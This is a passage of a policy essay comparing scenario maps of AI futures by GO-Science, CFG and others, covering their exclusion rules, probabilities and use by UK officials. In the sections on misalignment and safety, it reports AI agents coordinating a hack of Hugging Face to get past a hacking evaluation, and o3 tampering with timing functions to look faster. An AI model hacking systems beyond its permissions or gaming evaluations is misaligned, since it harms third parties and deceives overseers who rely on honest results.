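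In GO-Science's Take-Off, the US government gets the leading systems first. Its Five Eyes allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. This order of access is part of the story but has no axis, so it can't be varied separately from the rest of Take-Off, which includes an arms race and a misaligned system. Kilian and colleagues mention government control over access only in their definition of an arms race.

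A government might instead use early access to test models for dangerous abilities and then let the developer release them, while cooperating with other countries on safety. Neither map includes this case. An analyst could use three values: no early access, access for testing, and access for the government's own use. The parameter should refer to access to "unreleased models" rather than access "before release", because a developer may never intend to release some models.

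Kilian and colleagues' parameter for corporate safety governance comes closest to **agreed pacing**. At its strongest level, companies accept third-party safety standards and a common framework for controlling AI. But companies can follow the same safety standards and still race, so accepting them is different from agreeing to limit the speed of development.

CFG considered whether a leading company would cross a danger threshold that should make it pause under its own safety policy. It classed this as upstream and thought the company might find a way to continue. Even if the company paused, its rivals could carry on, which is the problem an agreement between developers is meant to solve. CFG's parameter for multilateral agreements and GO-Science's axis for global cooperation cover only countries. GO-Science suggests testing plans against universal support for industry safety standards, but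 it treats such support as a shock that it does not expect.

Adding all three conditions to CFG's map as yes-or-no parameters would increase the number of configurations from 512 to 4,096 and the number of pairs from 144 to 264. Some of the new pairs would be worth debating. For example, agreed pacing seems easier with a few developers than with many, and harder if one developer is far ahead and sees no reason to wait.

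Whether agreed pacing belongs on a map also depends on who is using the map. A leading developer testing its own strategy should treat pacing as one of its options. A European ministry has no part in negotiating the pace, so it should put pacing on the map and plan for outcomes with and without an agreement.

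## Which combinations are excluded, and whether the reasons hold

A map with all the right parameters can still miss a future if the analyst removes it. GO-Science in 2023 and CFG in 2025 each removed more than half of their configurations. Very few of these were contradictory, and most were removed because analysts judged them unlikely or of little use to policymakers. Events since then allow a first check on some of those judgements.

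### Few contradictions

The table sorts the known exclusions by the reason given for each.

| Map | Excluded | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues | A parameter paired with itself | None needed, since no configuration contains such a pair |
| GO-Science, 2023 | Unpublished combinations | Implausible or incoherent, with no record of which |
| | Largely benign futures | Relevance |
| CFG | Clear front-runner and narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement | Contradiction if the front-runner is American, otherwise implausibility |
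| | Escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI research | Implausibility |
| | Neither automated AI research nor scalable alignment | Relevance |
| | Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Relevance |

Only the front-runner rule involves a contradiction, and only in part, because the definitions allow a Chinese front-runner.

Relevance does most of the cutting on CFG's map. The rules on alignment and open weights each remove one of the four combinations of two yes-or-no parameters. They involve different parameters, so between them they would leave

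512 × ¾ × ¾ = 288

configurations and remove 224. All four rules together remove 302. About three quarters of the missing futures therefore break at least one rule that CFG justified by what matters to policymakers. A reader with other priorities could drop those two rules and work with 336 configurations instead of 210.

Events can show that leaving out a scenario was a poor decision, for example if policymakers end up facing that scenario, but they cannot refute the decision as they could refute a claim that the scenario will not happen.

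### The same share, but different strictness

GO-Science kept 13 of 32 configurations and CFG kept 210 of 512. Both shares are 41 per cent, but the match is a coincidence. If GO-Science excluded configurations only by rejecting pairs of values, it rejected at least 4 of 40 pairs, or 10 per cent. CFG rejected 3 of 144 pairs, about 2 per cent, plus one triple.

CFG could remove the same share with far fewer rejections because its configurations are longer. A configuration with k parameters contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and one bad pair is enough to eliminate it. That makes 10 pairs on GO-Science's map and 36 on CFG's. If analysts rejected a tenth of all pairs at random, the expected numbers of survivors would be

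GO-Science: 32 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 11

CFG: 512 × 0.9³⁶ ≈ 12

These figures are rough because real rejections aren't random, but if CFG had been as strict as GO-Science, it might have had about a dozen configurations left. That is close to the number of narratives it wrote, so it would hardly have needed to group them.

Kilian and colleagues seem to have removed almost nothing from their 15 million configurations, since they kept more pairs than their map contains. The share of configurations kept is a poor guide to quality, because a high share can come from caution about the distant future or from not checking at all.

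### State rivalry before automated research

CFG excluded scenarios with an arms race but no automated AI research because it thought governments would not make AI a national security priority without "exponential R&D-driven gains".

Rivalry in the ordinary sense had already begun when CFG drew up its map. The United States was restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, and CFG mentions export controls among the policies that the 2024 US election would affect. The experts whom Kilian and colleagues surveyed in 2022 gave an AI arms race a likelihood of 0.67 and AGI 0.51. They rated the two separately, so this doesn't show that they expected the race to come first, but they evidently didn't find the idea far-fetched.

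However, CFG's threshold is much higher than export controls. It requires both governments to have launched big projects aimed at gaining a decisive strategic advantage through AI. This is hard to verify from outside, because a government could keep such a project secret, and a public investment of $10 billion might have ordinary economic aims.

The threshold for automated research, a threefold speed-up of the whole research process, is easier to check. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

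Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. So a company whose engineers work three times as fast has not necessarily reached CFG's threshold.

All these figures are below three. CFG also counts abilities that nobody uses, so an observed speed-up is a minimum, but Anthropic has strong reasons to use whatever helps its research. So automated AI research in CFG's sense is probably still a "no".

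Other thresholds give a different answer. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold, which is progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

Refuting the rule would require showing that rivalry has reached CFG's threshold but automated research has not. It seems fairly clear that automated research has not reached it, but less clear that rivalry has. The rule therefore stands for now, although the reasoning behind it looks weak.

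In the rule's defence, leaders may need to see large gains before they commit money on this scale. A race without automated research might also be short, because the money would soon speed up the research. But AI's contribution is growing gradually, and a government might well act once AI doubles the speed of research. Even a short period could matter a great deal to diplomats, since it may be their last chance to prevent the race. A more cautious rule would exclude the arms race only if AI did not noticeably help AI research.

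### Misaligned behaviour before automated research

CFG put less emphasis on alignment in futures without automated research because it expected AI systems there to be less capable and less able to pursue goals by themselves.

Misaligned behaviour became a practical problem earlier than this suggests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, looking for a way past a hacking evaluation.

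This probably happened before AI could speed up research threefold. METR's figure for Anthropic was still about twofold in the autumn, though OpenAI's pace may have been different. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

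That last judgement is the best defence of the rule. CFG's parameter concerns alignment methods that still work when people can no longer give accurate feedback. People could probably still judge what the July agents were doing, and ordinary safeguards might have stopped them. CFG also claimed only that alignment would be less critical, and a break-in is much less serious than an existential disaster.

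But CFG's argument starts from the claim that agency would be limited, and hundreds of agents coordinated an attack anyway. A government that wants to prevent similar attacks needs a scenario in which alignment is unsolved and research is not yet automated. The rule excludes that combination, even though it was the situation in July 2026.

### Open weights without large-scale misuse

CFG was explicit that it left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse for the sake of relevance and "not because it is unlikely".

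2026 looks much like the future that CFG excluded, judging by what models can do. GO-Science's 2026 edition cites an estimate that open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones in about three months, and no misuse of AI has caused anything close to a million deaths.

CFG's thresholds make the comparison less certain. Even the largest closed models seem to have reached its 10²⁷ FLOP threshold for powerful open models only recently. Its threshold for economic damage is also hard to check, because investigators would struggle to add up losses from thousands of separate frauds, let alone show that open models caused them.

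Nobody can say with confidence that the excluded combination has occurred in CFG's exact sense. Even if it has, the rule would not be wrong, because CFG never claimed that the combination was impossible. Policymakers also learn more about emergency planning from a future in which something goes wrong.

The omission causes trouble when a ministry is deciding whether to restrict open weights. If every scenario with powerful open models includes a disaster, restrictions will always look worthwhile. The ministry also needs a scenario in which the models do little harm and many small companies and researchers depend on them, because a ban would do the most harm there.

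### High capability with slow adoption

No published rule excludes a future in which AI is highly capable but the economy is slow to adopt it. GO-Science still left it out of its 2026 scenarios by assuming that adoption follows capability, and the maps by CFG and by Kilian and colleagues cannot show it because they have no parameter for adoption.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the best reasons to restore the excluded combination. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider advanced AI transformative, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than capability will. Two of them had already developed this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet as "normal"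 technologies that transformed society.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A country could therefore have excellent AI for drug discovery in 2030 but few additional medicines. They ask whether institutions could test drugs faster, for example by replacing some trials with computer simulation. A health ministry therefore has some control over the speed of adoption, but it also has to plan around delays it can't remove.

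They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first evaluations of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Much professional work is open-ended too, so employers may find AI less useful than its test scores suggest. But if AI can't do the open-ended part of a job, its capability is arguably not that high, and that alone would explain slow adoption.

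The opposing view is that sufficiently capable AI will overcome such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues call this technological determinism. They attribute it to many heads of AI companies, who predict a century of progress within a few years, and to some of the industry's harshest critics.

Recent forecasts give this view some support. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Existing companies might take years to reorganise around such systems, but new companies could use AI for nearly everything from the start and take customers from them. The slowness of existing companies would then matter much less.

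Sales figures also suggest that customers are not holding back. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

Part of that acceleration comes from the mix of companies. Todd notes that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 1 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 0.1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Even so, 3-fold growth is fast for any product.

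Revenue shows that people are paying for AI, but it is weak evidence of how much they let it do without supervision. A law firm can buy a subscription for every lawyer and still have a person check each document. A useful adoption parameter would separate how many people use AI from how much autonomy organisations give it.

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues doesn't rule out slow adoption either, because it is about what AI will be able to do. Even if a system could automate all white-collar work, regulators, professional bodies and cautious managers could keep it from doing so for years.

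AI research may be the exception. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to change. Capability growth could therefore accelerate inside a few companies while daily life stays much the same. This future might look calm, and governments would feel little public pressure to act. But a stolen or misaligned system could do serious harm even if few businesses had adopted it.

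Neither side has shown that the combination is impossible, so it belongs on the map. Adding adoption to CFG's map as a tenth yes-or-no parameter would require judging 36 more pairs. If none of them led to a new rule, the number of surviving configurations would double to 420.

### Who judges the pairs

Different people decided what counted as implausible for each map. At CFG, the staff decided. CFG concedes that plausibility and relevance depend on the person judging, and says it tried to challenge its own assumptions in structured internal discussions. Its 20 outside experts commented on the resulting stories.

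The experts at GO-Science voted only after the elimination, so they could not bring back a combination that the team had wrongly removed.

Kilian and colleagues surveyed the widest group, but asked only about single values, not pairs. Ratings varied widely among respondents with basic knowledge, while those from more experienced respondents stayed closer to the average. Kilian and colleagues attributed this to the more nuanced judgement that comes with experience. Specialists may also agree because they have read the same arguments, in which case a panel of them could agree on a pair and still be wrong.

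In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used Anthropic's language model Claude to help judge pairs for a map of the next 1,000 years. They wanted to know what human technology might look like from far away, to guide astronomers searching for civilisations on other planets.

Their first map had three parameters:

- Economy: scarcity, non-scarcity
- Politics: rule by one, by few, by all, by none
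- Society: hierarchical, distributed

The parameter values combine into 16 configurations and 20 pairs. For each pair, Claude wrote short arguments for and against consistency. The researchers reviewed the arguments, corrected mistakes and scored the pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). They kept pairs that scored 2 or 3 and rejected the other eight, which left three configurations.

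Haqq-Misra and colleagues report that Claude saved them significant time but made some errors, and insist that people made the final assessment. Claude may still have influenced that assessment, because a reviewer who reads a fluent argument before forming an opinion is likely to be swayed by it. The researchers could have tested for this by scoring some pairs before they saw Claude's arguments and comparing the results.

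Some of the rejections are also debatable. Rule by one person was judged inconsistent with a distributed society, in which people mostly deal with each other as equals. But a single ruler might govern many self-organising communities and interfere very little. No configuration with rule by none survived either, so the map omits that value entirely, although it was meant to cover 1,000 years.

For a second map, of technology, the researchers applied a stricter standard and kept only pairs that scored 3, although moderate consistency had been enough for the first map. This removed 50 of 113 pairs and cut 360 configurations to 11. They describe the rejected pairs as "inconsistent or unlikely", but an unlikely combination, unlike an inconsistent one, could still occur over 1,000 years. The stricter standard did make the map easier to handle, and they mention that a smaller set would reduce the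 later work.

Their maps do pass a simple test, because they don't exclude the present. One of the three social configurations resembles today's world, and one of the eleven technological configurations is labelled "Earth 2024". CFG's alignment rule, read literally, would exclude the present.

Model-assisted judging would suit maps of AI futures, where the number of pairs seems to have discouraged people from judging them. GO-Science would have needed 375 judgements for its 2026 edition. A model could draft arguments for all of them in an afternoon, giving the team a written reason to accept or dispute for every pair. However, a model may reflect its developer's views on AI, so a team should probably use models from several companies and check most carefully the pairs that the models judge differently.

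### Why the rejected pairs should be public

Haqq-Misra and colleagues published the score of every pair, so a reader who disagrees about the single ruler can change that score and see which excluded configurations return. Readers can check CFG's four rules in the same way. They can find the reversed value for guardrails, compare the rule on rivalry with METR's estimates, and restore the futures that CFG left out for lack of relevance.

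None of this is possible with GO-Science's 2023 map. It excludes 19 of the 32 configurations, and although its team may have had excellent reasons for each rejection, no one outside can tell which configurations were incoherent and which merely seemed unlikely at the time. Those that seemed unlikely can become plausible within a year or two, and a department still using the map would have no way of noticing.

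A useful record would give the reason for each exclusion, its date, and the evidence that would reverse it. For CFG's rule on rivalry, the entry could read: "This was judged implausible in April 2025 and should be restored if Washington and Beijing both launch large state AI projects while AI speeds up AI research less than threefold."

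## What the maps have contributed to strategy and risk analysis

A map of AI futures could be useful in four ways. It could reveal futures that nobody had described, let officials test policies against several futures, give institutions a shared vocabulary, or suggest which warning signs to watch. MPs and ministers have used the UK scenarios as a shared vocabulary. The evidence for the other three uses is thinner, and much of it comes from the groups that made the maps.

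### Few unfamiliar futures

The mapping studies mostly describe familiar futures, although listing every combination should expose ones that people have overlooked. Kilian and colleagues came closest to a discovery with Accelerating Change, where safety standards improve despite rivalry between blocs of countries. CFG added Multipolar World because experts suggested it, not because anyone noticed a gap in the map.

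The maps contain less familiar combinations, such as fast takeoff with international cooperation on Kilian and colleagues' map and a long lead for one developer on CFG's. Both groups left these combinations out when they chose which stories to write.

Other researchers have cited the Kilian study mainly for its method. Sarma and colleagues cite it when they recommend exploratory scenario modelling as a supplement to existing models of how AI spreads through the economy, but they don't use its ratings or scenarios. They also thank Kilian for feedback on their review, so the citation is not fully independent.

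### Who has used the UK scenarios

GO-Science says that people across government have widely used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios are "in regular demand", but it doesn't name a policy that anyone tested or changed. Departments may keep such tests confidential, so actual use could be far greater than outsiders can see.

The clearest case of a department using the scenarios is the Department of Health and Social Care, which selected three of the 2026 scenarios for its own planning. This does not show that the department changed a policy because of them.

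The transcript of a Business and Trade Committee hearing on 8 July 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), provides independent evidence from parliament. Three weeks after the new edition appeared, the MP Charlie Maynard read out its warning of "potentially even existential harms" and asked what the government would do. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called this "a pretty low-probability scenario" but said the government should take it seriously because the impact would be high.

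Narayan treated the warning as part of one scenario, but GO-Science lists it among the findings of the whole exercise and adds that AI could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability.

Narayan also argued that Britain cannot stop very capable models from spreading out of China, so society has to become more resilient to them. GO-Science has had no scenario that combines high capability with open models since it dropped Unpredictable Advanced AI, so officials have no suitable scenario among the five for testing this argument. Chinese open models also spread in Open Frontier, but AI progress has slowed in that scenario.

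Another MP, Justin Madders, asked whether the government would regulate differently depending on the scenario, which is the kind of question GO-Science wrote the scenarios to help answer. Blair McDougall, a business minister, talked about attracting investment and left AI regulation to Narayan. Madders then turned to a third minister, but nobody answered his question. MPs used the scenarios in their questions, but the hearing gave no sign that ministers were using them to make policy.

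Outside government, Londonderry Chamber, a business association in Northern Ireland, recommended the 2026 scenarios to local firms for thinking about investment and skills. The law firm Burges Salmon published a summary of the first edition. The recommendation and the summary helped circulate the scenarios but did not test a plan against them.

### Common terms

GO-Science hopes that the scenarios will become "a shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government. In the 2024 war games that Sarma and colleagues describe, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. With agreed definitions, they could at least have seen whether they disagreed about policy or only about what AGI meant.

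But each map defines its terms differently. In GO-Science's Take-Off, the US government and American companies control access to the best systems, while in CFG's Take-off, a Chinese company publishes the weights of superintelligent models. Officials in London and Brussels could discuss "the take-off scenario" with opposite situations in mind.

Readers can also mistake scenarios for policy. The policy database Digital Policy Alert, in its entry *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, lists the first edition as guidelines with recommendations on governance structures. That edition identified some policies that might help in every scenario, but its main purpose was to let officials test their own policies. The 2026 edition opens with a notice that it is not a statement of policy.

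### Warning signs

Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six exercises that GO-Science recommends to departments. In one, a department identifies its own warning signs by asking what it would have to measure to know which future it was moving towards.

AI capability would be a late sign of which scenario is unfolding. Progress slows only after 2028 in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, and AI reaches its decisive level from 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. A department that watched only capability might see little difference between these futures until a year or two before 2030. Other signs could come sooner, such as the conflict that disrupts chip supply in Open Frontier.

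Automated AI research could give earlier warning of Take-Off. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. But AI companies hold the best data on it and have competitive reasons not to share it. CFG's map is useful here because officials can compare its threshold, a threefold speed-up of research, with outside estimates such as METR's.

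Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers for reassessment. If AI automates more than half of AI research, for example, planners should revisit any assumption that AGI is far off. They advise against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. A trigger that only starts a review lets officials consider the circumstances, but also makes it easier to do nothing.

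### Is business as usual impossible?

CFG drew five conclusions from its scenarios:

- AI may speed up its own progress
- futures without disruption are unlikely
- safety techniques face growing pressure
- AI may concentrate power
- societies need to become more resilient

CFG words the second claim more strongly in the headline of its press release, which calls a business-as-usual future "impossible", than in *The closing window for AI governance*, which calls non-disruptive scenarios "unlikely".

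Neither version follows from the map. Seven of the 210 configurations that the exclusion rules allow have working guardrails and no economically useful agents, automated research, escalating rivalry or powerful open-weight models. These seven differ only in the front-runner, the US lead and the multilateral agreement. One of CFG's own endings, A Bright Winter, comes close to these quiet futures.

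CFG also left disruption out of its parameters. It dropped job loss and rapid uptake from the list, so a configuration does not show how much society changes. Its claim of disruption comes from a separate argument that existing AI, once widely deployed, will transform work, education and politics even without further breakthroughs. CFG cites examples such as the language-learning company Duolingo, which told its teams to show that AI could not do a job before hiring a person.

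That argument may be right, but it depends on how quickly people adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a Danish study that found minimal economic effects through early 2024. They also point out that electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, so a slow start doesn't refute CFG. But it means disruption could take much longer than CFG's talk of a closing window suggests.

The exclusion rules favoured the conclusion that AI may speed up its own progress, because they raised the share of configurations with automated AI research from half to 80 per cent. CFG also cites outside estimates that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year while algorithms become about three times more efficient, a combined gain of 12- to 15-fold. These figures show rapid progress but don't measure how much of it is due to AI.

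CFG bases its conclusion about safety on tests of real systems, and the strength of that evidence doesn't depend on CFG's map. In one METR evaluation, for example, OpenAI's o3 model tampered with timing functions to make its work appear to run faster.

### What a single story can do

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows one path from the AI of that time through automated research to superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public account of the view that scaling up current methods will soon produce AGI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, presents it as one of two forecasting scenarios. CFG recommends it alongside its own work.

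Sarma and colleagues report that defenders of such detail argue it forces critics to identify the step they find implausible. A critic of *AI 2027* can say whether they doubt that AI will automate research, or that automation will speed up progress as much as the story assumes. Because the story has dates, readers can also compare it with events and with its authors' later opinions. By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

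Sceptics reply that a chain of plausible steps can add up to an implausible story. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Added detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely. This applies to every narrative that GO-Science and CFG wrote, because they added events and dates to their configurations.

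A set of scenarios is better than a single one for finding out whether a plan depends on one path. A government that read only *AI 2027* might prepare well for rapid automation of research but have no plan for a slowdown, or for capable AI that businesses are slow to adopt. But a set gives less guidance on what to do at each point along a path, because each scenario gets less space.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

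GO-Science excludes estimates of likelihood from its report, arguing that uncertainty about AI is too deep for more data or calculation to resolve. Sarma and colleagues make a similar case by pointing to defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. Probabilities can also be unhelpful, because knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening gives an official little idea whether a policy would change that chance.

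When scenarios are published without probabilities, people supply their own. Narayan called a scenario improbable without giving a figure or a source, and GO-Science had published no estimate for the committee to compare this with.

It is also unclear what the probability of a scenario would refer to. The events in the Take-Off scenario will almost certainly not all happen as written, but AI could still outperform experts at nearly everything by 2030. GO-Science adds that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, so the probabilities of the five would not have to add up to 100 per cent. Probabilities for parameter values, such as a capability score of 5, would be easier to interpret.

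Officials can do some things without any probabilities. If one policy does better than another in every scenario, they have a good reason to prefer it. If it does better in some and worse in others, they need at least a rough idea of the odds. Suppose a measure costs £1 billion, prevents a loss of £50 billion in one kind of future and achieves nothing in the rest. On average it pays for itself if the chance of that future is above

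1 / 50 = 2 per cent

Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 5 or 30 per cent can still agree on the measure. If it cost £10 billion, the threshold would be 20 per cent, and their disagreement would affect whether they supported it.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) makes a similar distinction about its own diagrams of how a catastrophe could happen. The diagrams can help people communicate and guide their actions without numbers, but quantitative risk analysis and decision analysis require numbers.

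A study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows a way to make probabilities more useful for policy. The experts judged how severe the harm from each risk might be between 2025 and 2030, first if governments and organisations added no new AI-specific safeguards and then if they adopted "pragmatic mitigations". The difference indicates how much the experts think those mitigations would help. GO-Science's scenarios cover only a future without new UK policy, so officials have to imagine for themselves what new policy would change.

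CFG gave its scenarios no probabilities, but it too wants governments to pair scenarios with "specific, quantified projections".

### Criticisms from the RAND review

Sarma and colleagues mainly criticize forecasts, but much of their criticism also applies to maps. Small teams build the influential forecasting models, and outsiders rarely try to reproduce them. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams look for ways a model could fail. Such a check might have caught the reversed value for guardrails in CFG's rules.

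Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry worked to meet. A widely read story about an AI race might likewise encourage governments to join one. A set of scenarios may carry less of this risk because it includes alternatives and doesn't single out an expected date. It could also prompt governments to prevent the futures it describes, which is partly the aim.

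Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, so they may make the same mistakes. The community around the maps is also small. Kokotajlo advised CFG, and he and Kilian gave feedback on the RAND review. But the reviewers also consulted Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to transform the economy much more slowly than Kokotajlo does.

A more basic objection is that AGI is not a single threshold, because AI can be excellent at one task and poor at another. A single capability axis like GO-Science's hides these differences. Sarma and colleagues answer that AGI is still a coherent idea if it means performing every task at the level of a human expert, but recommend tracking several abilities separately. CFG partly does this, with separate parameters for useful agents and automated research.

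The review also has limits. Language models wrote most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The researchers describe the result as a broad synthesis, not a systematic review. They focus on quantitative forecasting and largely assume that AI progress will continue. GO-Science and CFG both wrote scenarios in which progress slows, so their maps cover a possibility that the review mostly sets aside.

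### No measure of better decisions

Nobody seems to have measured whether morphological maps lead to better decisions. Sarma and colleagues cite no such study, although they could have missed one.

Forecasting has been tested more thoroughly. From 2011 to 2015, a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, scored forecasters on their accuracy and identified people and methods that did much better than the rest. Researchers can't score scenarios this way because scenarios are not predictions, but they could score the plans that people make with them. They could give some policy teams a map, others a single story such as *AI 2027*, and the rest an ordinary briefing. Judges who didn't know what each team had received could then test each plan against surprises.

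Such a trial should also include scenarios written without a map. Governments already work with AI scenarios in other settings. For example, *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted. If teams planned equally well with scenarios from an ordinary workshop, the work of listing and excluding configurations would be hard to justify.
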